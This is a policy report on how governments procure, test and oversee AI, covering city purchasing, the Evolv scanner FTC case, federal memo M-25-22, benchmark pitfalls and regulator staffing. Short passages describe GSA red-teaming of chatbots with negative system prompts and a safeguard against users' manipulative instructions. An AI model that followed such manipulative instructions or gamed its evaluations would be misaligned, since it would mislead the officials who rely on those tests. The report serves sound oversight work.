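One procurement director explained that price limits serve to sort purchases by risk. This makes sense for furniture, where a small order can't do much harm, but even a free AI tool can handle sensitive information. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed confidential government business to a company, which might then have used it to improve its models.

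Cities find it especially hard to refuse AI that arrives through an update because they already depend on the product. Several officials struggled to switch off AI features in essential office software, and some vendors would not let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal competitions. Their interviews explain well how this happens but not how often, because the researchers did not count purchases. Officials' memories would be a poor basis for a count. One employee said their city had never bought anything related to AI, but coworkers said it had.

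Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review, which can cover free and cheap tools as well as large contracts. One of the three ran its review through a central purchasing system that staff trusted to catch nearly everything. Most of the other cities had no such system, and in some, departments did not have to consult the IT office before buying software.

### Questions, answers and the power to refuse

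Some cities have begun sending vendors a questionnaire written by a coalition of local governments. It covers the system's training data, the conditions and results of its tests, and what the developers did to make it fair and reliable. The questionnaire lets non-specialists ask good questions, but judging the answers is harder. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions match the real values. Her department did not know what counted as a good answer.

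No single R-squared value is good for every purpose. A model that predicts demand for snow ploughs might have an R-squared of 0.7, meaning that it accounts for 70% of the variation in demand. That would be impressive if the city's current method scored 0.4, but useless if a simple average of past winters scored 0.75. An official who can't interpret the number alone can still ask how the current method scores on the same data.

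Many vendors refused to provide results for separate demographic groups or to say whether they would train their models on the city's data, often saying the information was proprietary. In one city, an IT director named in the study as Rebecca cancelled a purchase after the vendor withheld basic performance figures for this reason. She could do so because the city council had made the AI review compulsory. In other cities, reviewers had the same concerns but no authority over the decision, and purchases went ahead even though the vendors had not met the city's standards. Hiring a specialist would not have helped those cities unless they also gave that person a say in the decision.

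Officials also disagreed about who should check a system once it is in use. One vendor of gunshot detectors neither shared results nor advised the city on how to evaluate its product, so city staff devised their own measures. Some officials welcomed doing their own evaluations because it stopped vendors from choosing which results to report. Others thought vendors should do the evaluations, or doubted that they themselves had the skills.

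### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners called Evolv Express to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of making false or unsupported claims about the scanners. By then they were in more than 800 schools in 40 states.

According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, so visitors would not have to empty their pockets or bags. It also claimed that AI made the scanners faster and more accurate than metal detectors, and that they cut staffing costs by 70%. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says a typical contract costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, about five times as much as ordinary metal detectors. According to the FTC's complaint,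 as quoted by the EFF, the scanners detect only metal objects, and harmless ones can set them off.

In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had reportedly missed. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The sensitivity setting involves the same trade-off as the alert threshold on a stroke program, since a scanner that catches more knives will usually stop more laptops and ring binders too. A buyer who knew this could have asked Evolv what share of weapons the scanner caught and what share of unarmed people it stopped, both at the same setting. Evolv then couldn't have quoted its detection rate from a strict setting and its false alarm rate from a lenient one.

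Some buyers did test the scanners. Cera and Koppelman report in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that the safety director of a school district in Madera had law enforcement officers walk through them carrying many kinds of weapon, and knew that small knives could pass at the lighter settings. Their publisher had a financial interest in good news about Evolv because its investment fund held shares in the company. A test like Madera's is worth doing, but it can miss a serious weakness. If a scanner catches all 20 weapons in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, and officers who know it is a test may not hide a knife as a student would.

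Other buyers relied on results from daily use, which are easy to misread. Over seven months in Dorchester County, Maryland, the scanners raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans, and staff found 123 weapons. That is an alert in 23% of scans, and about one alert in 270 was for a real weapon. These figures don't show how many weapons got past the scanners. In Prince William County, staff found 72% fewer weapons other than guns in the scanners' first school year, and a school board member took this as a sign that the scanners were a good investment. Students may have brought fewer weapons, but staff would also have found fewer if the scanners missed most of the weapons.

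The staffing claim was easier for a buyer to check. Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and another $250,000 a year for staff to run the scanners, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Over four years, the staff cost more than three times as much as the equipment. To test the claim, the district would need to know how many people ordinary metal detectors would have required. The district considers the scanners an effective deterrent.

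Evolv's problems became public mainly through incidents in schools and outside investigators, without anyone needing access to the company's software. A district in Utica, New York, cancelled its contract after a stabbing in 2022, according to NBC Chicago. IPVM, a research group that covers the security industry, repeatedly criticized Evolv's marketing before the FTC acted.

No court decided whether the allegations were true. Evolv neither admitted nor denied them in the settlement, which a judge approved in December 2024, and it paid no fine. The company disagreed with the allegations and said that the FTC had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) allows Evolv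 to make performance claims only if it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. That means evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. A purchasing team could put the same condition in its request for proposals.

### What federal agencies must now do

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the US president's office, has tried to build more of these checks into federal purchasing. Under OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum also known as M-25-22, agencies have new duties at each stage:

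- Before seeking proposals, they must bring together officials with relevant expertise, list the likely risks and, as far as practicable, judge whether the AI could affect people's rights, safety or access to services.
- When comparing proposals, they must test the products "to the greatest extent practicable".
- In the contract, they must secure the right to monitor and evaluate the system regularly, with test data that the vendor cannot see. They must also address privacy, ownership of data and the cost of switching to another vendor.
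- After the award, they must oversee performance and, where practicable, set criteria for retiring the system.

The memorandum's duty to test is stronger than it appears in GAO's summary, which lists testing before award as something that agencies "are encouraged" to do. But the duty is limited to what is practicable, and an agency with nobody who can design a test may reasonably decide that testing isn't. The memorandum's examples of useful expertise include data, cybersecurity and law, but each agency has to find the specialists itself.

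OMB's rules also exclude national security systems and intelligence agencies, as well as common commercial products in which AI is a minor part, such as a word processor that suggests text. This second exclusion means agencies don't have to review every spelling checker, but it also leaves out the AI features that city officials found hardest to refuse. For contracts the rules cover, agencies must consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding a new AI feature, but they don't have to require it.

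The rules apply to contracts for which agencies sought proposals from the end of September 2025, and to renewals after that date. Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to update their own procedures. GAO treated the memorandum as current in April 2026. OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026), an entry added to an international policy database on 6 May, also lists it. Neither source shows whether the memorandum was still in force unchanged at the end of 2026. Federal guidance on buying AI can be short-lived, and this memorandum replaced one that was about six months old.

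### Can a contract stand in for expertise?

A vendor normally knows much better than the buyer whether its product works, and a contract can make the vendor act on that knowledge. Suppose a school district offers to pay full price for a scanner only if it stops fewer than 10% of visitors. A company that expects its scanner to stop 23% should refuse or ask for different terms, and either response gives the district a reason to doubt the scanner, even if no one there understands the software. OMB strongly encourages agencies to buy this way, by specifying the results they want and, in some cases, linking payment to them.

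However, the district in this example has made a serious mistake by setting only one target. The vendor could meet it by making the scanner less sensitive, which would let more weapons through. The district also needs a target for weapons caught, and staff would have to send test weapons through regularly to measure it. Good contract terms reduce the expertise a buyer needs, but somebody still has to understand this trade-off before the district writes the contract.

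Buyers also have to get vendors to accept the terms. The cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues often failed to, and one found that its contract entitled it to only five support calls. A small city has less bargaining power than a federal department and is less likely to have specialists, so the buyers that most need protective terms may be the least able to get them.

A right to cancel limits how much a buyer loses on a bad purchase. Evolv's settlement with the FTC, an unusual test of how buyers use that right, required the company to let some schools leave their contracts without paying for the remaining years. The offer excluded schools that had run a trial of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners or later expanded their use, presumably because they'd had a better chance to judge the product. Evolv (2025) announced that 60 of the 65 eligible customers kept their contracts.

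Many of those schools were probably satisfied, since they had used the scanners for well over a year. But some may have kept the scanners because they had no replacement ready or did not want to explain the removal to parents. Cera and Koppelman quote an email from Dorchester County's records whose writer defended the scanners by saying "Doing nothing was NOT an option." A school that had never measured how many weapons its scanners missed would also have had little basis for dropping them. The 92% retention rate is therefore better evidence of how buyers behave than of how well the scanners work.

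A purchasing agency that wants the right to cancel a contract should negotiate it itself, because it can't count on a regulator to provide one. Two of the five FTC commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC had the legal power to impose the cancellation terms. Holyoak thought it did not, while Ferguson called her view sensible but concluded that it did.

Such a right is most useful when an agency can compare the product with its existing tools and leave before staff depend on it, as Veterans Affairs did when it abandoned SoKat. A purchasing team can do the same without much technical knowledge by keeping the old method running during a trial and deciding beforehand what improvement would justify the price. This approach suits products whose mistakes are frequent, easy to see and do little harm, such as a chatbot that sends residents to the wrong office. It works much less well for a weapons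 scanner, because a school may not discover that the scanner missed a knife until someone has used the knife.

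## Can an agency test an AI system without relying on the applicant's data?

An agency can stop paying for a failing product only if it notices the failures, and users often can't see the most serious ones. Measuring them requires running the product on cases with known answers. The applicant has usually done this already and submits the scores. Government bodies in the United States and Britain also run or commission their own tests. These cost more and need a specialist to design them, but they avoid several problems that can make even honestly reported scores misleading.

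### How honest results can mislead

A company can mislead an examiner without inventing any results if it leaves out the hospitals where its system performed worst, or if it never tests the system at difficult sites. It might test at hospitals that already use its products because their staff are easy to reach, and those hospitals may have newer scanners than most.

Developers may also reuse one set of held-out cases, adjusting the program after each round of failures. The program gradually comes to suit those particular cases, even though nobody trained it on them.

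Sometimes test cases leak into the training data. One scan of a patient may go into the training set and another into the test set, or a language model may have trained on a web page that contains the test questions and answers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test cases leaked and the program gets all of them right from memory. If it is 80% accurate on the other 800, it will score 84% overall.

Unreported trials can inflate a score even when every test was fair. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a tool, each truly 80% accurate, and tests each version on 100 fresh cases. The scores will vary by chance. About three-quarters will fall between 76% and 84%, and the best score will be about 87% on average. An examiner who receives only the best result has no reason to doubt it. But that version is no better than the other 19, and it would score about 80% on another 100 fresh cases.

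If the agency required a score of 85%, each version would have about a 13% chance of passing. The company would have about a 94% chance that at least one of its 20 versions passed. Larger tests reduce the problem. With 1,000 cases for each version, the best score would average about 82%.

### Asking the applicant for more

The easiest remedy is for the agency to ask for a list of every test the company ran, with the version, date, site and score. An examiner who sees all 20 scores can work out that they average about 80% and ask for a new test of the version the company chose. The company could still leave a failed test off the list, but it would then be making a false statement instead of staying quiet.

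With little effort, the agency can also ask for separate results for each site and group of people. A test of police software in Britain shows why an average alone can be misleading. Police across the UK use a face recognition program to compare images of suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, to test it. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the program returned the right person in more than 99% of searches for people who were in the database.

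The laboratory also measured how often the program returned a match when the person being searched for was not in the database. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that this happened in 5.5% of searches for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. If 80% of the searches had been for white subjects and the rest split evenly between the other two groups, the overall rate would have been about 1%, which would not have revealed the gap.

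Police had searched the database by face since 2013, but the Home Office did not commission the test until the winter of 2023. Acting on the results also took time. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for more than a year before the Home Office admitted it. Police forces had successfully argued against a measure that addressed the bias, complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the problem only about a week before responding publicly, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office has since bought a replacement, which the laboratory found could run without significant differences between groups.

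Examiners should interpret results for small groups of cases with care, because chance can make a site look bad, just as it can make a version of a tool look good. If a tool's true accuracy is 80% at each of 20 hospitals and each hospital tests it on 100 cases, the lowest of the 20 scores will average about 72%. A low score at one hospital is a reason to test again there before drawing a conclusion.

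### A secret test set

An agency can test an AI system without relying on the applicant's data by collecting its own test cases and keeping them from the vendor. The federal purchasing memorandum M-25-22, as reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), requires an agency that evaluates a system independently to define its own secret test data, which should be as similar as possible to the data the system will handle in use.

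A large exception to the rule lets agencies have vendors do the testing "when most appropriate", as long as officials monitor it closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough to reproduce. An agency with no specialists may well choose this option, and it would then be relying on the applicant's data.

It is also hard for an agency to keep its test cases secret when a product runs on the vendor's computers, because the vendor receives the cases the first time the agency uses them. OMB requires contracts to bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. It also tells agencies to consider building a test environment on their own networks, which protects the cases better because it doesn't depend on the vendor keeping a promise.

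For years, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, has tested developers' face recognition software on images the developers have never seen. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes a main test set of 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. Chance has little effect on scores from a test set this large.

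Developers could still learn from their scores which changes work best on NIST's images. Partly to slow this tuning, NIST accepts only one submission from each developer every four months, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the rules for one of its biometric tests, NIST also says that it can't show developers the images on which their software failed. These limits slow the tuning but don't stop it, since a developer can still get up to three scores a year.

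By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 programs to NIST's test of whether two photographs show the same person. The results let buyers compare products on the same test instead of relying on each company's own. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's first entry placed 112th at best, on photographs taken at borders. The program missed 1.08% of true matches at a setting that wrongly accepts one in a million pairs of photographs of different people.

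Vendors still choose which results to advertise. In August 2026 IDEMIA reported that it had placed first in every mugshot identification test and had cut its visa identification errors by more than 40% since 2025, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). A buyer whose cameras produce blurrier pictures than a visa office's should instead look up NIST's results for that kind of image. NIST tests several kinds, which in 2018 ranged from visa photographs to selfies and webcam images, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

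The General Services Administration (GSA) tests chatbots before admitting them to USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try them. According to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, GSA checks each model for unsafe output such as hate speech, measures how well it answers questions, and has testers try to make it misbehave (red-teaming). In FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*, Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, says testers first run the model without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), then with an ordinary one, and then with a negative one. He also wanted to see how well the models matched what companies had advertised to agencies.

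GSA repeats its tests over time, and officials told GAO that they need the results to decide whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. Neither GAO nor FedScoop reports any scores, so it is unclear how often the tests have contradicted a vendor's claim or whether they have changed what any agency bought.

### Paid trials and testing in use

A paid trial costs even more, because the agency pays several vendors to attempt the same task before it chooses one. The Defense Department ran trials of this kind for Maven, using small contracts to try out vendors. GAO gives no results from them, but it says the programme's staff included computer scientists, software engineers and testing specialists. Maven is therefore weak evidence that a team without such experts could organise a trial.

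A trial with several vendors can also overstate the winner's accuracy, as with the 20 versions. If five vendors' products are all 80% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, the best score on 100 cases will average between 84% and 85%. The agency should test the winner again on fresh cases before writing the trial score into a contract.

Even a fair trial can differ from daily work, so the last and usually most expensive remedy is to test the product in use. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has explored this in its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and officials try out ways of regulating medical AI. For the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, it chose seven products from 51 applications. All seven went through workshops with experts, and three also went through further testing.

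One of the three, TORTUS, listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Its developer tested two safeguards, first in a controlled setting and then on real consultations. The first safeguard, which removes statements that the language model has made up, worked in both settings, though less well in real use. It cut the share of text that strayed outside the product's purpose from 2.2% to 0.3% in the controlled test and from 2.9% to 1.3% in real use, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

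The second safeguard blocks users' attempts to manipulate the model with improper instructions. It worked well in the controlled test, which contained many such attempts, but made no significant difference in real use because doctors were not trying to manipulate the product. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that manufacturers may prepare for rare conditions and miss the ordinary variety of real use. About 39% of real notes contained some sign of material outside the product's stated purpose when no safeguards were active, compared with 20% when both were.

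In the Airlock, however, MHRA helped to shape the questions and advised on methods, but the companies carried out every test and analysis themselves, so the testing is not independent. TORTUS's result is still fairly believable because the company reported that one of its own safeguards had little effect, but a regulator can't count on every applicant to be so frank.

### What a test can miss

An agency that wants its own test set has to build it. To measure an accuracy of about 90% to within 3 percentage points, it needs nearly 400 cases, and somebody has to establish the right answer for each. The agency must also replace cases as its work changes or as vendors learn what the test contains. MHRA's report considers a national set of pathology images for testing diagnostic software and warns that a poorly governed one could become outdated or unrepresentative. Who would own and maintain the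 set is undecided. A hospital might also need its own check, since its laboratory may prepare and scan tissue differently.

The official answers may also be wrong. Octopath, another product in the Airlock, looks for dividing cells in images of tissue. The company said the program found 32% more of them than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra cells were dividing. A test that treated the pathologists' count as correct would have counted those cells as errors.

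A test also covers only the situations its author thought of. Suppose an official writes 200 questions for a city's chatbot, all in correct English. The chatbot could answer them all correctly and still fail residents who misspell the name of a benefit or ask two things at once. Drawing questions from past enquiries would help, though not with problems nobody has raised yet.

General-purpose systems are harder to test because they have no single task. A model that avoids hate speech and answers general questions well might still invent a date when it summarises a medical file, so an agency that wants summaries has to test them separately. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. In March 2026 GSA announced that it would work with NIST's AI centre on clearer and more consistent tests for USAi.

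Written output also takes a lot of work to mark. NHS England used the Airlock to study a tool that summarises patients' records at discharge from hospital. Automatic measures of completeness and readability helped to monitor the tool but could not replace clinicians' judgement. Marking by a second language model was not sufficient on its own.

### What a non-specialist can run

Most of the difficulty lies in designing a test and interpreting surprises, and much of the work in between is routine. For software that finds relevant pages in disability files, an agency could divide the work like this:

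| Task | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Choose the measures, the number of cases and the passing score | A testing specialist, with staff who handle disability claims |
| Mark the relevant pages in each file | Two claims staff working separately, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Keep the files from the vendor, run the software and count its errors | Any official with written instructions |
| Compare results for handwritten and typed pages, or for different offices | Any official, using a template from the specialist |
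| Explain an unexpected result, or decide whether an update has made the test obsolete | A testing specialist |

This division is a judgement based on how such tests work, since none of the programmes above has reported how well non-specialists run them. It suits products whose answers are plainly right or wrong. For a chatbot or a note-taking tool, markers need to know the subject well, and a specialist has to check that they mark consistently.

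The officials running the test also need a rule about retries, agreed before the first attempt. Suppose the passing score is 85% on 100 cases and a vendor's product is truly 80% accurate. If the agency lets the vendor retry with fresh cases after each failure, the product has about an even chance of passing within five attempts, even if it never improves.

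## How do agencies train examiners and keep specialists?

An agency that needs machine learning expertise, for example to design its own tests, can train its existing staff or hire specialists and try to keep them. The US patent office puts thousands of examiners through courses. The FDA's device centre recruited AI specialists but lost many of them in one weekend in 2025.

### What new patent examiners learn

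New US patent examiners start in small groups organised by technology. *Ensuring reliable and durable patents* (Evans and Spyrou, 2025) describes the eight-week induction that the office was moving towards. It has about 40 hours of orientation and 280 hours of lessons, practice and group work. The 120 courses cover patent law and the office's tools, including how to search and how to write a rejection. Examiners need these lessons whatever their technical background, including machine learning.

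Examiners then work on real applications under a supervisor. They get up to 37 hours on topics specific to their technology centre (the large division that contains their art unit), 58 hours on later stages of procedure such as appeals, and a 40-hour course on court decisions. Technology-specific topics therefore take up at most 37 of about 455 hours, or 8%, and some of those 37 hours go to search exercises and filing rules.

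The office hires science and engineering graduates, so this balance makes sense if they already know their field, but it works less well when the field changes. An examiner who handles cancer tests told auditors that some applications now apply AI to biology, and that each of these takes extra time to understand and search. The auditors held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners for GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025). Most groups wanted training closer to their own technology and said examiners have to teach themselves when something unfamiliar arrives.

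The office lowers an examiner's output target to allow for time spent in training. But an examiner who stops partway through an application to learn how a neural network works generally has to use the hours allotted to that application. Supervisors can grant more time, though examiners told GAO they seldom get enough.

Examiners qualify to sign their own decisions through a programme that lasts about 18 months and includes close review of at least 34 of their decisions. The review should catch legal mistakes, but it will catch technical ones only if the reviewer knows the technology.

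The USPTO now wants new examiners to start on live cases earlier, according to IPO's *USPTO Officials Highlight Backlog Reduction, AI Tools, and Anti-Fraud Efforts* (2026). New examiners will therefore depend more on their supervisors, and forum users in the study by Bateyko and colleagues described supervisors who disagreed about AI. Supervisors will also have many newcomers to oversee, since the office plans to hire about 900 examiners in fiscal 2026 and 1,100 in fiscal 2027, according to Robertson's *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up* (2026). USPTO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026) includes only 542 additional examining positions for fiscal 2027, so perhaps half of the 1,100 will replace people who leave.

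### Optional courses on AI

Most AI training comes from voluntary courses. In fiscal 2023 the USPTO held more than 200 AI courses taught by outside scientists and engineers, and examiners viewed them more than 8,000 times. The office also announced a 21-course AI curriculum from Carnegie Mellon University. It began another lecture series in October 2024, and its on-demand library has more than 600 technical courses covering all fields.

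The office had 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal 2024, so 8,000 views averages slightly less than one per examiner. But the same total could come from 1,600 examiners watching five courses each, in which case more than four in five examiners watched none. The total also doesn't measure whether viewers understood the material or ever examine AI applications. Optional courses probably attract people who are already interested, and the examiners who most need them may not realise it.

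Examiners and managers have long disagreed about whether technical training should be compulsory. In 2005 examiners told GAO that they needed it to keep up with their fields, while managers thought that examining applications was the best way to stay current. Reading a hundred machine learning applications does teach an examiner the vocabulary and what companies are working on. But applications are a poor guide to what practitioners consider routine, because applicants have every reason to present their methods as new.

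### Does the training change decisions?

No published evaluation appears to have compared examiners' decisions before and after AI training. The nearest attempt was auditors' advice that the office assess whether examiners had the technical skills their work required and measure progress in closing any gaps. According to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2016), the auditors closed this recommendation as implemented after the office began asking examiners in which technical areas training would help them most.

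That helps agencies plan courses, but it reveals only the gaps that examiners know they have. An examiner who demands details that any practitioner could supply, as in *Kirti*, is unlikely to ask for a lesson on standard training methods.

Comparing error rates before and after a course would also not show whether the course worked, because other things change at the same time. In 2019 the office gave examiners about 9% more time per application on average. Its quality reviewers later found fewer decisions that broke the rules, 1,984 in fiscal 2023 compared with 2,708 in fiscal 2020. But in the same period the office introduced AI search tools and rewrote its performance appraisals. GAO found that the office had not rigorously evaluated the effect of the extra time, and the office would have the same trouble isolating the effect of a course.

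A better method would be to offer a course to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves afterwards. The office already has quality reviewers who check about 12,000 randomly chosen decisions a year, and in fiscal 2024 they found that about 7% mishandled obviousness. If a good course cut that to 5%, the office would need about 2,200 reviewed decisions from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The random checks cover little more than one decision per examiner per year, so the office would have to review many more from the volunteers.

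The agency could also give trained and untrained examiners the same applications. A unit of 36 senior examiners already tests changes to the examination process this way. In 2024 it compared examiners who read the applicant's list of earlier work after doing their own search with examiners who read it after making a decision. A similar trial on machine learning applications would keep differences in workload from affecting the comparison. Someone with machine learning expertise would have to mark the results, because the ordinary quality reviewers may miss the same things as the examiners they review.

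Search training should be easier to assess. The USPTO has started a training series meant to close the gap between its search strategies and those of private searchers. The office could take patents where private searchers found an important document that the original examiner missed, and count how many of these documents newly trained examiners find.

### Training for purchasing staff

Congress tried to address the same lack of knowledge among federal buyers with the AI Training Act, which became law in October 2022. The Act requires OMB to provide AI training for staff who work on federal purchases, including contracting officers, programme managers and people who test systems. The courses must explain how AI works, what it can do for the government and what risks it brings, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. OMB must update them at least every two years, and the requirement expires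 after ten.

The General Services Administration has run training series under the Act since 2023, and thousands of federal employees have signed up. The Act requires OMB to measure participation and collect feedback from attendees, but not to find out whether they write better contracts afterward. No published study appears to have measured this either. An agency could check by counting how many requests for proposals from before and after the training specify a test on the agency's own data.

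Even good courses can't replace data scientists and software engineers. All five agencies in GAO's 2026 audit still had trouble getting access to these specialists more than three years after the Act passed.

### How the FDA lost AI specialists in 2025

Sean Boyd, a former director at the device centre, told MedTech Dive that a new device reviewer takes about two to three years to train and settle in. This is one official's estimate, and he gave no separate figure for AI. It is plausible because a reviewer has to learn the law and the agency's earlier decisions as well as the technology. An engineer who joins from an AI company already knows some of this, but can't use that knowledge fully until they learn the rest.

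In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed probationary staff across the health department. Probationary employees have usually been in their jobs for less than two years and are easier to dismiss. The device centre lost many of the people it had recently hired for their knowledge of AI. By Boyd's estimate, they would still have been learning the job, so the agency had paid for much of their training but had not yet got the full benefit.

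Estimates of the number of people dismissed from the centre range from about 200 to 240, roughly a tenth of its staff. A dismissed AI expert told MedTech Dive that about half of their division had gone. The expert's dismissal letter cited poor performance, despite strong earlier reviews. A current employee said that the centre's science and engineering laboratories, which advise reviewers on unfamiliar technology, had lost nearly a quarter of their staff.

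Jason Brooke, an attorney for one company, had a meeting with the FDA on the Tuesday after the dismissals to discuss a 510(k) application. The lead reviewer phoned that morning to say that the administration had let go all three subject matter experts due to attend. This left the reviewer without the people who could answer the technical questions.

Losses like these do the most damage in small teams. Richard Lewis, a specialist in device regulation quoted in *Experts* (Eglovitch, 2025), said that a division of 50 could absorb the loss of one person but that a small specialist team would struggle without one or two. The dismissals also saved taxpayers less than their number suggests. A lawyer told Eglovitch that fees from device manufacturers partly funded half of the jobs.

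The agency called many of the probationary workers back, but there is no public count of how many were AI specialists or how many accepted. A second round of about 200 dismissals at the centre in April spared reviewers and fell mainly on administrative staff, according to Citeline's *CDRH Staff Cuts Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers*. But the office that trains the centre's employees was hit especially hard, which will make it more difficult to prepare replacements.

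Other people left by choice. The FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence advises reviewers and companies on AI and other software. Its director, Troy Tazbaz, returned to the software company Oracle in January 2025, and his acting successor, Sonja Fulmer, moved to the Mayo Clinic that summer. *Key digital and device leaders depart FDA* (Aguilar, 2025) reported in December that the next acting leader, Jessica Paulsen, was also leaving after 15 years at the agency. Refilling the probationary positions would not replace someone like Paulsen, who could remember why the agency had made its earlier decisions.

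The exact size of the device centre is no longer public. By August 2025 it had lost 22% of its staff, according to ProPublica's *How Deeply Trump Has Cut Federal Health Agencies*, which compared entries in the health department's staff directory. That would be about 500 of the 2,260 employees it had in 2024. ProPublica calls its count an underestimate because it left out workers who had received layoff notices but were still on leave. The centre normally publishes its headcount in its annual report but omitted it from the 2025 edition, and the department did not supply one when MedTech Dive asked.

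### Why meeting deadlines doesn't settle the question

The centre nonetheless kept up with its work. It authorised 124 novel devices in 2025, compared with 120 the year before, although it received about 1,000 more submissions of all kinds. It reported that it was on track to meet the main review deadlines it had agreed with industry. Al-Faruque reports that the average time for a premarket approval decision fell from 333 days to 248. These figures are evidence against predictions by lawyers and lobbyists in February 2025 that reviews would slow and deadlines would slip.

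A reviewer short of time can meet a deadline by asking fewer questions, so met deadlines don't show that reviewers examined applications as carefully as before. Lawyers who deal with the FDA told MedTech Dive that letters listing problems with 510(k) applications had become less detailed, sometimes too vague for the company to respond properly. Some said a new reviewer had taken over partway through and reversed the previous reviewer's position. In one case, the agency discussed with a company how to analyse its AI's performance, then changed its expectations a year later.

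The lawyers' complaints are consistent with a centre that has lost some institutional knowledge, and the deadline figures don't rule this out. But lawyers represent applicants and tend to remember the cases that went badly, and a new reviewer who is stricter than the last may be right. To measure quality, the FDA could ask experienced reviewers to re-examine a sample of files from 2024 and 2025, without telling them the year or the decision, and compare how many serious problems the original reviewers missed in each year.

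Staff shortages can also affect work that the review deadlines don't cover. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) found that the FDA's inspections office often did not read manufacturers' progress reports on recalls or visit hospitals to check that recalls had worked. Officials said they had too few people and prioritized the most dangerous cases. The agency also missed its three-month goal for formally closing recalls 74% of the time. These figures cover fiscal 2020 to 2024, so the 2025 cuts did not cause the problem, but a hiring freeze that year stopped the office from filling three new recall jobs.

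The centre's policy work slowed too. It issued 21 guidance documents in 2025, down from 38, though the main reason may have been that the administration wanted less regulation.

In spring 2026 the health department said the FDA was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators. On 25 March the government's jobs website listed 13 FDA vacancies. If Boyd's estimate is right, reviewers who joined that spring will not be fully trained until 2028 or 2029.

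### Pay and job security

Most US federal employees are on a pay scale whose top salary in 2025 was $195,200. Large AI companies pay experienced engineers far more. Congress has created exceptions, including a 2016 law that lets the FDA exceed the scale for some scientific and technical staff, but a regulator is still unlikely to outbid an AI company for someone the company badly wants to hire.

In its budget, the patent office requests money to keep examiners' pay competitive and to offer recruitment incentives, while assuming no general federal pay rise in 2027. It also sets aside about $239 million for overtime and production incentives. Examiners in GAO's focus groups said the office offers no similar reward for quality. Production bonuses may therefore help keep fast examiners but do little to keep those who understand neural networks.

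Public agencies have traditionally made up for lower pay with secure jobs and good benefits. Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, told ProPublica that the cuts had undermined that job security and would make it harder to recruit scientists. If he is right, the FDA will have to pay more to attract the same person. No published study has measured how pay and job security affect AI specialists' decisions to join or leave these agencies, so it is unknown how much more.

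### Hiring from industry

An agency can shorten training by recruiting from the companies it regulates. In early 2026 the FDA chose Rick Abramson to lead its digital health centre, according to Radiology Business' *FDA picks radiologist to fill key AI-related role*. He was the centre's fourth leader in about 13 months. Abramson is a radiologist who had overseen radiology at a chain of nearly 200 hospitals and then been chief medical officer of Annalise.ai, now Harrison.ai. That company makes the stroke program Annalise and filed the petition to exempt radiology software from 510(k) review.

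Someone with this background knows what an examiner can't learn from an application, such as which tests companies usually run before they choose the results to submit, and why hospitals reject products that the FDA has cleared. But he arrived while the FDA was considering an application and a petition from his former employer. His centre doesn't decide which devices may go on sale, which reduces the conflict of interest, but it advises on reviews and helps shape policy for the whole industry.

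US ethics rules cover some of these situations. For one year after leaving a company, an official should normally stay out of any specific matter in which that company is a party, if a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality. The agency can authorise the official to take part if it decides its need for the official outweighs the concern. A separate criminal law bars officials from matters that would affect their own finances, for example through shares they still own in the company, however long ago they left it.

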